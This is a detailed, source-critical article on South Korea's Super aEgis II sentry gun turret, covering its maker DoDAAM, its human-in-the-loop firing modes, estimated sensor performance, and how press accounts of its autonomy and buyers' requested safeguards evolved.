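# The Super aEgis II gun turret and South Korea's export of automated gun stations

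## The turret, its maker and the three degrees of human control

The Super aEgis II is a gun turret that watches an area with cameras, picks out people in it and aims a heavy machine gun at them. DoDAAM Systems, a private company in Daejeon, South Korea, showed it to the public in 2010. As originally designed, the turret could find a person, warn them by loudspeaker and shoot without an operator. The firm later offered it with a human approving each shot, reportedly because buyers asked for safeguards. If that report is right, customers brought about this limit on the weapon's autonomy without any treaty or government requiring it. The report is hard to check because few outsiders have handled the turret.

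### Who aims and who decides

A remote weapon station is a powered gun mount with cameras that an operator aims and fires from a distance, to stay out of the line of fire. Asia Business Daily's *Kyeongin Tech Challenges Large Enterprises with Proprietary RCWS Development* describes the operator watching the battlefield on an indoor monitor and shooting from there. Much of the type's success is due to the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, which developed its station in the late 1990s. According to StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, Kongsberg had delivered more than 20,000 of them, most to the United States. Even with an advanced mount, the operator still finds the target and decides to shoot.

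Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), define sentry guns as turrets that automatically detect and track targets and can potentially engage them too. The Super aEgis II fits this definition as well as that of a remote controlled weapon station, which is how Army Guide, an online directory of military equipment, lists it in *Super aEgis II Robot*. Boulanin and Verbruggen class it as a robotic sentry weapon, but add that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" might be a more accurate name for such guns as armies now use them.

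Three more terms describe what the cameras and software achieve. Detection means seeing that something is there, recognition means telling what class of thing it is, and identification means telling which one it is. The usual intruder on the Korean border is an animal, according to StrategyPage, and most of the people who cross are North Koreans trying to escape. A camera that picks up a warm shape at night has detected it. Software that decides the shape is a person and not a deer has recognised it. Identification would mean knowing that the person is a particular defector. As Boulanin and Verbruggen explain, these guns rely mainly on heat and motion, and they cannot even tell a civilian from a soldier.

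In automatic engagement, the gun fires on a detected target without a person approving that shot. A gun designed for human confirmation cannot fire until a person approves the shot. Most writers on the subject use a finer scale, based on the person's place in the "loop" from detection to firing.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each shot. Sentry Tech, a gun that Israel has used along its border with the Gaza Strip, reportedly works this way. It alerts an operator to a person in the zone. The operator then takes control, warns the person through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to shoot.

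With a human on the loop, the machine may fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Close-range air defence guns such as the Phalanx, which warships use against incoming missiles, can work this way. Missiles arrive too fast for the crew to approve each shot, so the crew supervises and steps in if something goes wrong.

When a human is out of the loop, no one supervises the weapon in real time. The active protection systems on some tanks come close to this, because they detect an incoming rocket and fire at it too quickly for anyone to authorise or supervise the interception. The crew can still switch the system off, so "out of the loop" describes each interception better than the system as a whole.

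Speed is a much weaker reason to automate a sentry gun than to automate the Phalanx or the tank systems. Those systems shoot at projectiles, while a sentry gun shoots at people, who take minutes to walk up to a fence.

The Super aEgis II offers all three degrees of human control, and the buyer configures its firing mode, or autonomy setting. According to an account relayed by Boulanin and Verbruggen, the in-the-loop setting requires the operator to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the firing command by hand. How much this protects anyone depends on how well the operator checks before giving the command. Turret operators seem prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, because each one monitors several turrets at once, if StrategyPage is right about the control rooms.

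### A simulator company that built guns

DoDAAM (the press also writes Dodaam, DoDAMM and DoDamm) began in aircraft electronics. This account of its early history comes from *선조들의 얼을 첨단 기술에 담는다*, a column on member companies in the Korean journal 항공우주 ("Aerospace"), which includes a company timeline to 2007. In the mid-1990s Samsung Aerospace was leading South Korea's programme for an advanced jet trainer, but Korean industry lagged well behind in aircraft electronics. Samsung set up an in-house electronics team modelled on Israel's Elbit Systems. The team worked at Sacheon on control electronics for the KF-16 fighter and the T-50 trainer. When the country's aircraft makers merged into Korea Aerospace Industries, the team regrouped, and in 2000 it became DoDAAM Systems.

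KAIA, the industry association, writes in *Korea Aerospace Industry 2018-2019* that DoDAAM began as a subsidiary of Korea Aerospace Industries and later became independent. The two accounts are consistent if the Samsung team was part of the merged company before leaving, but neither identifies DoDAAM's owners at any date.

Flight simulators made up about 74 percent of the firm's business around 2007, according to 항공우주, with aircraft electronics at 20 percent and robots at 6 percent. The firm had built trainers for the F-4, the F-5, the T-50 and the UH-60 helicopter, and one for crews of the Mistral anti-aircraft missile, whose real rounds were too expensive to fire in practice. In 2002 it won a state technology certificate for the system that pushes back on a simulator's control stick, which requires very precise control of the torque and position of electric motors. A motorised gun mount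 requires closely related skills, which may help explain the firm's move into weapons.

The robot line began with the aEgis, which 항공우주 calls the first guard robot developed in Korea. It had an M-16 type rifle or a machine gun on a stand with thermal and ordinary cameras, and it could fire only forwards. The article describes a system that opens fire automatically when something suspicious appears, but it also lists a semi-automatic setting, in which the gun fires under the direction of a central control room, to guard against accidental shots.

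In at least one setting, the control room already controlled firing about three years before the Super aEgis II appeared, and well before the press reported that buyers had asked for safeguards. The report could still be true, since DoDAAM could have left the setting out of a newer and heavier gun and restored it on request. But the earlier setting weakens the claim that foreign customers gave the firm the idea.

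Army Guide's directory entry *aEgis II Robot* lists rifle and light machine gun calibres, 5.56 and 7.62 mm. Its *Super aEgis I Robot* entry lists a 12.7 mm machine gun, a 40 mm grenade launcher or a portable anti-aircraft missile, so "Super" seems to mark the move to heavier weapons. Army Guide gives the Super aEgis II the same weapons, size and weight as the Super aEgis I, and the clearest difference is how far down the gun can tilt. The entries for all three models list both manual and automatic firing, with some kind of safety.

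None of these entries has a date. Their order here is based on the model numbers and the timeline in 항공우주, which places the aEgis in 2000–2005 and work on products derived from it in 2006–2007. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the Athena, an armed unmanned vehicle, as a version of the Super aEgis II on a ground vehicle, but according to the same timeline, DoDAAM had an Athena by 2005. Perhaps the firm later fitted the newer turret to an older vehicle.

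### The border and the armistice

The turret's designers had in mind the demilitarized zone (DMZ), a strip about four kilometres wide that has separated North and South Korea since the armistice of 1953. The zone crosses the whole peninsula, with large armies on either side. Nobody is supposed to be inside without permission, and somebody has to watch it at all hours. The turret's maker promoted the first aEgis by arguing that guard duty is long, dangerous and hard for a person to sustain. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, South Korea invested in both the Super aEgis II and a rival Samsung gun, the SGR-A1, for potential use in the zone.

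Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the armistice prohibits the deployment of weapons in the DMZ and conclude that neither gun has ever been deployed there. The trade site Army Technology refers instead to limits on weapons and treats deployment along the border as unconfirmed.

The caution seems right. The armistice rule covers the zone itself, so a gun on the southern edge could overlook the strip without standing in it. The rule also hasn't kept other guns out. Both sides have had guard posts inside the DMZ since the 1960s, and in May 2020 they exchanged machine-gun fire across it. The prohibition is therefore weak evidence that this gun was never placed there.

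### From the 2010 unveiling to the last trace

- 2010: DoDAAM completes the turret, by Boulanin and Verbruggen's dating, and shows it at the Korea Robot World exhibition. The technology site behind New Atlas' *South Korea's autonomous robot gun turrets* gets to look it over in person, and reports a fully autonomous mode, a manual mode and exports to the United Arab Emirates.
- July 2015: the BBC publishes a long feature on the turret. Later accounts of the buyers' request for safeguards lean on it heavily.
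- November 2017: Boulanin and Verbruggen list the turret as in use, one of only three models of sentry gun they could identify anywhere.
- 2018–2019: DoDAAM's page in the KAIA brochure carries a labelled picture of the Super aEgis II with its 12.7 mm gun.
- September 2019: the state trade agency's catalogue of Korean arms, KOTRA's *Korea Defense Products Guide* (2019), has no DoDAAM entry in its contents pages.
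- June 2020: StrategyPage claims that a Super aEgis II in a concrete tower failed to fire during the exchange in the DMZ the month before.

StrategyPage's 2020 item is the latest press mention of the turret and also the least reliable. It gives no source for naming this particular turret, and it dates the turret's introduction to 2015, five years after visitors saw it on display. The brochure is therefore the last reliable evidence. The turret's absence from KOTRA's catalogue means little, because the catalogue covers major systems that the state has designated, and a privately developed turret might never have qualified.

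Craft's undated business directory entry, *DoDaam Systems*, lists the company as active and private, with Choi Kyu Sun as chief executive. Whether DoDAAM still sells the Super aEgis II is unclear. There is still demand for the wider product type. Asia Business Daily reported in April 2026 that Kyeongin Tech, an actuator maker, was developing its own remote weapon station.

### Where the evidence comes from

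Most of the technical detail comes from the maker, DoDAAM. The Army Guide entry for the aEgis II includes an unrelated sentence about a cockpit trainer for the F-4 fighter, which makes sense only if someone copied the text from the firm's brochure. DoDAAM evidently wrote its page in the KAIA brochure too, since the page ends with an appeal for readers' attention to the firm's growth. This material is good evidence of what DoDAAM offered for sale, but it is poor evidence of how the gun performs and no evidence of how anyone has used it.

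Press coverage adds a little independent evidence. New Atlas' visit to an exhibition shows that the turret existed in 2010 and that its autonomous mode was part of the sales pitch, but the gun could not be tested there. The 2015 BBC feature matters more, though most later writers know it only second-hand. Boulanin and Verbruggen's SIPRI study bases its account of the turret on that feature and DoDAAM's product page. The study cites DoDAAM for the statement that every current user had chosen the in-the-loop setting, so its version of the claim and the one in the press both come from the manufacturer.

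Records of sales and deployment could answer many questions, but they are scarce. KAIA's export tables break sales down by country, not by product, and its production figures cover aircraft and space programmes but do not list guns separately. Studies of human operators, and comparisons with the SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech, do not depend on DoDAAM. They can show how people tend to behave when a machine needs their approval to fire, and what rival makers chose to offer, but not how a Gulf customer used its turrets.

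Even with better access, it would be hard to avoid relying on the maker. DoDAAM is a private company, and its customers are armed forces with little reason to publish how they configure their guns. The setting is also not visible from outside, so a photograph of a turret on an air base wall would show the cameras and the barrel but not whether the gun was set to require a password.

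## What the maker's specifications say the turret can do

An engagement with the Super aEgis II starts the same way whichever autonomy setting the buyer chooses, and the turret performs most of the steps by itself. DoDAAM's figures, many of them relayed by Army Guide, are detailed enough to follow the gun from search to shot and to estimate how much its cameras can make out at a given distance, but they include no measure of how often the turret is right.

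### An engagement, step by step

The turret searches without anyone steering it, using two cameras on a motorised head. The head can rotate continuously and tilts from 20 degrees below the horizontal to 60 degrees above. By day the turret uses a colour camera with a zoom lens. At night it uses a thermal camera with a wide and a narrow field of view, and a laser that lights up the scene. Army Guide lists "independent" operation of the sensors and the ammunition, which presumably means that the cameras can look around while the gun stays still.

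The turret detects people using software that picks out movement in the video and by sensing body heat against colder ground. The listed range for a person is 3 km by day and 2.2 km by night, the distance at which the thermal camera supposedly picks up a man-sized target. Detection doesn't require a person either, though it can alert one. According to Army Guide, the control station that DoDAAM sold with the Super aEgis I had alarm lights, a digital map and a recorder for up to 16 video channels.

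Tracking software then follows the target. Gyroscopes steady the head and image processing steadies the video, which matters most when the turret is mounted on a vehicle. DoDAAM claims that the Super aEgis I can track several intruders at once, but each turret has only one gun, and the specifications do not cover which intruder it would aim at first.

A laser range finder measures the distance to the target by timing a pulse of light there and back. The gun needs the distance because a bullet drops and slows as it flies. A 12.7 mm round takes about a second and a half to travel 1 km, and a walking person covers about two metres in that time, so the gun also has to aim ahead of anyone who is moving. It is unclear whether the turret calculates this lead. A diagram in Boulanin and Verbruggen, based on DoDAAM's page, labels one part a "remote reckoning system". That could mean a computer that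 calculates the aim, but it may be a mistake for the remote cocking mechanism that Army Guide lists on the lighter aEgis II.

The turret can speak to people before firing. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that DoDAAM built it with a speech interface to "interrogate and warn" the people it detects. The warning needs no operator, but interrogation is less plausible because the turret would have to hear and understand the answer. Sound takes almost nine seconds to travel 3 km, and a shouted reply would not carry that far. The same study found that speech software in 2017 could handle only simple queries, with a fairly high fault rate. A real exchange would probably need an operator using the microphone at the control station.

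Motors then point the gun, again without a person. The gun tilts down only 20 degrees, so when mounted 10 metres up a tower, it cannot hit anyone within about 27 metres of the tower's foot. For the Super aEgis I, which tilts down 40 degrees, that distance would be about 12 metres. A buyer would need a second turret, or soldiers, to cover the area around the first.

In the last step, the turret fires a 12.7 mm machine gun or a 40 mm grenade launcher. Army Guide also lists a portable anti-aircraft missile as an option. A person can load the ammunition remotely, and gyroscopes bring the gun back on target after recoil. Firing is the only step where the autonomy setting determines whether the turret must wait for a person. Army Guide does not explain what the "safety" on firing is, but it lists a quick switch to manual operation in an emergency.

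The listing also mentions a "slave mode". *South Korea's Auto-Turret Can Kill a Man in the Dead of Night*, a Gizmodo article, describes this as a mode in which a remote operator aims and fires. In gunnery, "slaving" a gun usually means making it follow another sensor or station. If DoDAAM used the word in that sense, the term specifies what directs the gun's aim but not who approves the shot.

Gizmodo also writes that the turret can lock onto and fire on a person 3 km away, but the listing gives 3 km only as the daytime detection range. Army Technology described it as the distance at which the turret can "lock onto" a target, and Gizmodo turned it into a firing range. Army Guide gives no firing range for any of DoDAAM's guns. It lists the same 3 km for the aEgis II, whose rifle or light machine gun could not reliably hit a person at that distance. The Super aEgis II's heavy gun reaches further,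 but armies usually put its effective range at a little under 2 km, and Israel's Sentry Tech, with a machine gun of the same calibre, reportedly covers a strip nearly 1,500 metres deep. So the Super aEgis II can probably detect people well beyond the range at which it can hit them.

### Conflicting figures

The listings differ on several points, and even within Army Guide's entry for the Super aEgis II, the short list of specifications conflicts with the more detailed one.

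| | Short list in Army Guide | Detailed list in Army Guide | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 120 kg without weapon | under 140 kg without weapon | 140 kg (New Atlas); 308 pounds, or 140 kg (Gizmodo) |
| Camera zoom | 30x | 35x | 35x (New Atlas, Gizmodo) |
| Height | 786 mm | under 760 mm | none |
| Turning speed | none | 90 degrees per second sideways, 60 up and down | 60 both ways (Boulanin and Verbruggen) |

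Both weights exclude the mounted weapon, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The short list's weight, zoom and dimensions are the same as those in the entry for the Super aEgis I, and seem to have been copied from it. The detailed list matches what New Atlas reported after seeing the turret in 2010, so 140 kg and 35x are probably the right figures for the Super aEgis II. The detailed list also contains an error, giving "35x" for sideways rotation.

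A quoted weight of about 200 kg for the Super aEgis II probably includes the gun and its ammunition. The R150S, a light remote weapon station from the Australian maker EOS, weighs 100 kg bare and 170 kg with a 12.7 mm gun and 200 rounds. Adding the same 70 kg to the Super aEgis II would bring it to between 190 and 210 kg ready to fire.

The turning speeds are harder to reconcile, since both sets appear to come from DoDAAM. Sixty degrees a second would be ordinary. Kongsberg's *PROTECTOR RS6* (2026), the data sheet for a much heavier station, lists the same sideways speed. The difference hardly matters for tracking people on foot, since someone running at 5 metres a second across the gun's view, 100 metres away, crosses about 3 degrees each second. It matters only when the turret swings to a new target. Half a turn takes two seconds at the higher speed and three at the lower.

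### How much the cameras can make out

The 3 km figure is only a detection range. Recognising a shape as a person takes more detail, and engineers have long estimated how much with the Johnson criteria. John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, presented them in 1958. He measured detail in line pairs, each one dark bar and one light bar, and studied how many an imaging system had to resolve across a target for observers to have a 50 percent chance of completing a task. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives his results as 1 line pair for detection, 1.4 for judging which way the object faces, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification.

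The number of line pairs across a target falls in proportion to distance. If the same camera at the same zoom resolves 1 line pair across a person at 3 km, it resolves 4 at a quarter of that distance. Applied to DoDAAM's two detection ranges, the criteria give these distances:

| Task | Line pairs | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (something is there) | 1 | 3,000 m | 2,200 m |
| Orientation (which way it faces) | 1.4 | 2,100 m | 1,600 m |
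| Recognition (what class of thing it is) | 4 | 750 m | 550 m |
| Identification (which member of the class) | 6.4 | 470 m | 340 m |

One line pair needs at least two pixels, and a standing person is about half a metre wide. At 3 km the person may be only two pixels wide and seven tall. At 750 metres the person is eight pixels wide, and at 470 metres about thirteen. A face at 470 metres would be about four pixels wide, so "identification" in Johnson's sense is closer to telling a man with a rifle from a man with a rake than to knowing who he is.

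These distances are rough because Johnson's numbers have margins of error. At the limits of all those margins, daytime recognition could begin anywhere from about 470 to 1,170 metres.

The distances in the table are also those at which the turret would succeed only half the time. Leachtenauer, an imaging specialist, calculated in a 2003 conference paper that 90 percent success takes about 1.75 times as many line pairs as 50 percent. On that basis the turret would detect 90 percent of people only out to about 1,700 metres by day, and recognise 90 percent only out to about 430. Another published version of the formula puts the ratio at 3.56, which shortens the detection distance to about 840 metres. DoDAAM gives no probability with its ranges, so the 3 km could equally be the distance at which the turret nearly always succeeds. In that case the distances in the table are too short.

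Searching takes time as well. In Sjaardema and colleagues' formula, the chance of finding a target grows with the time spent looking, and an observer who looks for the average time needed to find one has about 63 percent of the chance they would have with unlimited time. This could seriously limit a turret that has to watch the whole horizon. Suppose that the thermal camera's sensor is 640 pixels wide, a common size, and that a person at 2.2 km spans two of them. Each view then covers 160 metres, and the turret needs about 86 views to cover the full circle. The wide field of view makes the sweep faster, but it also makes each person smaller in the picture, which shortens the range.

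The calculation assumes fixed zoom. If DoDAAM measured its 3 km figure with the lens at a wide setting, zooming in would increase every distance in the table. But the company had an incentive to quote its best figure, so full zoom seems more likely.

It also assumes clear air and a plain background. Haze, rain and fog scatter light. New Atlas reports that the turret works "in any weather conditions", but the listing includes only image enhancement for fog, snow and rain. A thermal camera also needs a difference in temperature between the person and the ground, which may be small on a Gulf summer evening.

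Observers also differ. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment on recognising letters and symbols in which individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 percent, and they complain that the models still leave out such differences. DoDAAM's software, which looks for people, could do better or worse than Johnson's human observers, who looked for military vehicles on a screen.

*New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004) goes further and calls the criteria "fundamentally flawed". Johnson counted only the finest bars an observer could resolve and ignored how clearly coarser detail came through. The criteria therefore rate two cameras with the same limit as equal, even though their pictures can differ greatly in quality. The paper proposes a replacement that accounts for coarser detail, but it requires camera measurements that DoDAAM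 has not published.

Some makers publish a recognition range, so their customers don't have to estimate it. For its larger R600S station, EOS lists day-camera ranges of more than 12 km for detection and more than 5.6 km for recognition. The ratio between them is about 2.1, whereas Johnson's numbers would give 4. One possible reason is that haze cuts detection at 12 km much more than it cuts recognition at half that distance. With the same ratio, the Super aEgis II would recognise a person by day at about 1,400 metres. Even on that generous estimate, over more than half of its advertised range the turret can detect something moving and warm but cannot reliably identify it.

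### Explosives and uniforms

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the turret can also sense whether a person is carrying explosives under their outer clothing, and that DoDAAM was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by the features of a uniform. They cite the 2015 BBC feature for both claims.

The claim that the turret can detect explosives is hard to reconcile with its equipment. Army Guide lists a colour camera, a thermal camera, a laser illuminator and a laser range finder, none of which can detect a chemical. A thermal camera can sometimes show a thick object under a coat, because the object blocks body heat and leaves a cooler patch. The turret might therefore detect something bulky strapped to a person's chest, but it could not distinguish a bomb from body armour or a radio.

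The target would also have to be close. By the Johnson criteria, the thermal camera could just detect a sharply outlined package 30 cm across at about 1,300 metres, and a viewer could recognise what kind of object it was at about 330. Cloth would blur the outline and shorten both distances. Army Guide's undated listing mentions sensor packages to suit a buyer's needs, so DoDAAM may have offered an extra sensor, or it may have added the feature after the listing was written. But a manufacturer with a working bomb detector would surely advertise it, and the listing does not mention one.

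The software for telling uniforms apart was still a plan when Boulanin and Verbruggen described it, and there seems to be no later evidence that DoDAAM finished it. The idea is reasonable in daylight. A camera needs only a few pixels to record the main colour of a person's clothes, so the software might distinguish a white robe from a green uniform well beyond 470 metres. Two camouflage patterns would be harder to tell apart, because armies choose them to blend into the landscape. At night the thermal camera records heat, so printed patterns and badges mostly disappear and only shapes such as a helmet or a pack remain.

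Even perfect uniform recognition would not always show whether a person is a threat. A farmer wears neither side's uniform. A North Korean soldier who crosses the border to defect may well be wearing his own, and software that worked correctly would mark him as a foe. Samsung's SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender, but Boulanin and Verbruggen do not mention any such feature on DoDAAM's turret.

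Their statement that these guns cannot tell civilians from soldiers is therefore compatible with both claims. A bulky coat is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that its wearer is a soldier. If the uniform software had worked, it might have helped the guns distinguish soldiers from civilians in good light.

### Missing measurements

No army, laboratory or journalist seems to have published a test of the turret's accuracy or its false alarms. The closest thing to a performance report is StrategyPage's unsourced claim that the gun failed to fire in 2020, and a failure to fire would not be evidence about accuracy. The only test standards in the specifications are American military ones for ruggedness and electromagnetic interference, which do not test whether the turret can tell a person from a deer.

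The false-alarm rate matters for this kind of weapon because it watches all the time and rarely sees an intruder. Suppose the software classifies the scene once a second, or 86,400 times a day, and raises a false alarm once in every 10,000 times. It would then raise about nine false alarms a day, and if one real intruder came each month, only about one alarm in 260 would be genuine. These rates are invented, and the real ones may be far better or far worse. When an operator has to confirm each target, a false alarm leads only to a check of the screen, provided the operator really looks, but under automatic engagement it can lead to a shot.

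Army Guide also gives no figure for accuracy, listing only "high firing accuracy on the move". EOS quotes a firing stability better than 1 milliradian for the R150S. A deviation of 1 milliradian moves the point of aim by one metre at 1 km, or about two body widths. Without a comparable figure for the Super aEgis II, nobody outside DoDAAM and its customers can say at what distance a burst would hit the person it was aimed at, or how likely it would be to hit somebody standing next to them.

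The specifications also don't cover what happens when the turret loses its connection to the control station, which runs over a network cable or, optionally, wirelessly. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, published details on Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets fired at tanks, suggest that when it is fitted to an unmanned vehicle, it shuts itself off if it loses contact with the remote operator. A Super aEgis II that needs an operator's command to fire should also stop firing if the connection breaks, since the command cannot arrive. In a fully autonomous setting, the gun could still fire without the connection, and operators would no longer be able to stop it.

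## What press reports say about automatic firing and the buyers' request

DoDAAM has offered the Super aEgis II both as a gun that can fire without an operator and as one that waits for a person's command. The main explanation of how it came to offer both is a five-sentence passage in Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 SIPRI study. The substance of that passage comes from a 2015 press feature.

### The account in the SIPRI study

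Boulanin and Verbruggen write that DoDAAM originally meant the turret to carry out every step of an engagement by itself. Prospective users "reportedly expressed concern that it might make mistakes" and asked for safeguards, so DoDAAM revised the turret to include three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the first, the operator enters a password to unlock the gun, then gives a manual input that permits it to shoot. According to DoDAAM, all users at that time had chosen this mode.

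In this account, the users asked for safeguards. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not say that the users asked for a person to approve each shot or wanted DoDAAM to remove automatic fire. DoDAAM seems to have decided how to meet the request, and it kept full autonomy as an option.

The change to the turret may also have been smaller than the three modes suggest. The gun does the same things in the same order whether a human is on the loop or out of it. The difference is whether an operator is at the screen with a working override, so a buyer could switch from the first mode to the second by having the operator leave. The revision may therefore have added only one new lock on firing and a way of describing the remaining options.

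The password is a slightly odd answer to the users' reported worry. It checks who is at the console, which helps against misuse or an accidental shot, but it doesn't help identify whether a target is a soldier, a defector or an animal. Only the manual input gives anyone a chance to catch that kind of mistake. It is also unclear how long the gun stays unlocked. If the operator enters the password once per shift rather than before every shot, each later shot takes one deliberate act instead of two.

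The study appeared in November 2017, but DoDAAM's statement about its users comes from the July 2015 feature, so "current" users means those of 2015. There were few of them, and "all" may mean two armed forces, since Boulanin and Verbruggen name only Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as export customers. DoDAAM would know how it delivered the turrets, but whether it would know about later changes depends on who can switch the mode. If that takes a DoDAAM technician, the statement is fairly good evidence, at least for 2015. If an operator can do it from a menu, the firm could only repeat what its customers told it.

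### One feature and one company

In a single footnote, Boulanin and Verbruggen cite the BBC feature for the original design, the buyers' request, the three modes and the users' settings. The feature is also their study's only source for the exports to Qatar and the Emirates. They draw on background interviews with experts elsewhere in the study, but they cite none for this passage.

SIPRI's statements vary more in wording than in sourcing. SIPRI writes that buyers "reportedly" made the request and attributes the account of users' settings to DODAAM, but it describes the original design and the revision without qualification. It also uses the word "therefore", which presents it as settled that the request caused the revision. A reader could easily think SIPRI had established the unqualified claims separately.

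The BBC presumably got the story from DoDAAM, since only the firm and its potential customers would know what was said in sales talks, and no customer seems to have discussed them in public. SIPRI probably took the story from the BBC, and neither SIPRI nor those who cite it are likely to have added new evidence.

DoDAAM had reasons to say that it limited the gun at its customers' request. By 2015 governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for two years, and a coalition of campaign groups wanted a ban. The story makes DoDAAM look both able to build a fully autonomous gun and responsible about selling one. But a manufacturer gains little by admitting that buyers expected its gun to make mistakes, so that part is less likely to be invented. It is also what one would expect cautious officers to say about a machine gun that picks its own targets.

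A rough calculation shows why repeating DoDAAM's story adds no evidence for it. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and thinks DoDAAM is twice as likely to tell the story if it is true as if it is false. Hearing it from the firm raises the odds to two to one, or about 67 percent. A research study and news articles that pass on the firm's story leave the figure at 67 percent, because they would have passed it on either way. If an officer from a buyer's air force then confirmed the story independently, and the reader thought that five times as likely if the story is true, the odds would rise to ten to one, or about 91 percent. The factors of two and five are guesses, and someone who trusts DoDAAM more or less should change them, but the repetitions would still add nothing.

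In 2020 StrategyPage published an account in which customers ask for the opposite. It says the turret normally works under an operator and has "numerous safety features" against accidental firing, but that most of these can be changed at a customer's request, so that the software detects a person and then fires. Both accounts could be true of a gun with configurable modes. But StrategyPage gives no source, and it wrongly dates the turret's introduction to 2015, the year of the BBC feature. This suggests that its writer had read the feature, or something derived from it, and may have reversed the request.

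The same item claims that DoDAAM and the South Korean military tested the turret extensively in autonomous mode, especially its ability to detect people at up to 3 km. If so, the tests mainly covered the sensors, and a good result would be little evidence that the gun chose the right people to shoot. StrategyPage also says it is unclear whether the turret has ever hit anyone while firing automatically.

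### Who the prospective users were

Boulanin and Verbruggen don't give the prospective users' nationality. The idea that they were Middle Eastern is an inference from the known customers, but a prospective user may never have bought a turret. They may also have been Korean, since South Korea invested in the turret for possible use on its own border, and its army would have had as much reason as anyone to worry that the gun would shoot the wrong person.

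Some evidence still supports the inference. Around 2007, 항공우주 reported that DoDAAM was in export talks with several Middle Eastern countries because of the older aEgis gun's service in Iraq. The Emirates were the only export destination that the press named in 2010 and 2011. Gulf armed forces therefore probably discussed the Super aEgis II with DoDAAM before it was finished, but this doesn't show that they made the request, or that they were the only ones who did.

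### From "can fire" to "fires"

No press report from 2010 to 2013 seems to mention a request from buyers. The reports do describe how the gun fires, and those closest to DoDAAM all allow for human involvement in firing.

New Atlas, whose reporter saw the turret at the 2010 exhibition, describes a fully autonomous mode, "firing first and asking questions later", and a manual mode "for more human intervention". "Asking questions later" is the reporter's own joke, and it doesn't fit a turret that DoDAAM built to warn people before shooting. Geeky Gadgets (2010), another gadget site, called the gun "fully automated".

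Reuters later interviewed Park Sung-ho, a vice-president of DoDAAM. Gizmodo quoted him in October 2012 and credited Reuters. Tara Cleary's video report *New Machine Gun Kills from 2 Miles*, whose script appears on Military.com, also cites Park and seems to draw on the same interview. Cleary says the system "requires no human presence" and is "all operated robotically from a distant control room".

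Those two statements seem to conflict if "no human presence" means that no person is involved, because a control room is of little use without people. Cleary probably meant that nobody has to stand beside the gun. Park's words fit that reading. He told Reuters that "non-human guarding and monitoring robots" could take over work soldiers were doing, saving manpower and lives. Guarding could include shooting, but in the quoted remarks he doesn't mention who would decide to shoot.

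Later reports left out the control room. The gadget blog TechEBlog reprinted Cleary's script almost word for word but stopped after "requires no human presence". Giant Freakin Robot's *South Korean Super Gun Can Target You From 3km Away*, which repeats Park's arguments about manpower and casualties, says the turret "requires no human presence at the controls". The last three words turn a remark about where the operator sits into a claim that there is no operator. Cutting a sentence and adding a phrase were enough to make a gun that could fire by itself sound like one that did.

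Some retellings were accurate. Gizmodo mentioned both the autonomous mode and the one with a remote human controller. Army Technology reported that the turret could detect and lock onto a target, but did not address who fires. eTeknix, a technology site whose undated article seems to follow the 2015 feature, writes that the gun can identify, track and shoot targets "theoretically without the need for human mediation". That is a fair summary, but the page's URL includes the blunter claim that the turret "can decide" to shoot.

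The reported range grew in much the same way. Cleary wrote that the turret could repel an attacker from up to 3 km, but DoDAAM gave that figure as the distance at which it could detect a person by day. Giant Freakin Robot reported that it could "blast" a target at that distance, and eTeknix gave the gun a range of about 4 km.

Unlike most press reports, StrategyPage (2011) says in an April item that human operators "actually control whether the turret weapon can fire or not". This is weaker evidence of human control than it looks, because the item may mix up several guns. It names the Super aEgis II and then describes the South Korean towers as using a 5.56 mm machine gun, "although some are said to have 12.7mm". The smaller calibre belongs to DoDAAM's older aEgis models, so the remark about operators may be partly about those. "Can fire" is also ambiguous, since an operator who unlocks the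 gun and then lets it choose its targets also controls whether it can fire.

Because of these errors, someone who read in 2012 that the turret had nobody at the controls, and in 2015 that it needed a password, would conclude that the buyers' request had put a fully automatic weapon under human control. Much of that apparent change came from differences in the reporting.

### Whether the safeguards came before the sales

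The dated reports put some kind of human control over firing at least as early as the first reported export.

| Date | Source | Human role in firing | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | 항공우주, on the older aEgis | Semi-automatic setting under the control room's command | Talks with Middle Eastern countries |
| December 2010 | New Atlas | Manual mode alongside the autonomous one | Emirates |
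| April 2011 | StrategyPage | Operators control whether the gun can fire | Emirates |
| October 2012 | Gizmodo | Remote controller aims and fires in "slave mode" | None mentioned |
| July 2015 | BBC feature, relayed by Boulanin and Verbruggen | Three modes, one with a password and a manual input | Qatar and Emirates |

Army Guide's undated entry for the Super aEgis II also lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety". A New Atlas article helps to date part of the entry. Its reporter wrote that the day camera had an "enhancement feature" for bad weather, putting the phrase in quotation marks, and then described a "dual FOV, autofocus" infrared sensor. Army Guide's detailed list has the same terms in the same order. The reporter was presumably copying from a DoDAAM brochure, so the text behind that list probably existed by December 2010. The list includes the emergency switch to manual operation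 and the "slave mode".

The line about firing appears in Army Guide's shorter list, which seems to come from the entry for the Super aEgis I. The line is older still, since Army Guide's *aEgis Robot*, the entry for the first gun in the series, has it word for word. The entry for the aEgis II has "Manual/Auto Firing with Dual Safety". DoDAAM evidently reused the phrase from model to model. The "safety" in it is therefore unlikely to be the safeguard that prospective users of the Super aEgis II asked for, unless Army Guide's text for the oldest gun dates from long after the gun.

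"Safety" may not refer to a person's approval. On a firearm, a safety is usually a catch that blocks the trigger. A "dual" safety could be a mechanical catch and an electronic lock, and a password might count as the lock. The first aEgis entry describes a gun that "remotely fires upon demand", which implies a person making the demand. It also describes a control station capable of "Autonomous Scanning, Detecting, Tracking & Firing", so DoDAAM seems to have advertised both firing on a person's command and autonomous firing from the start.

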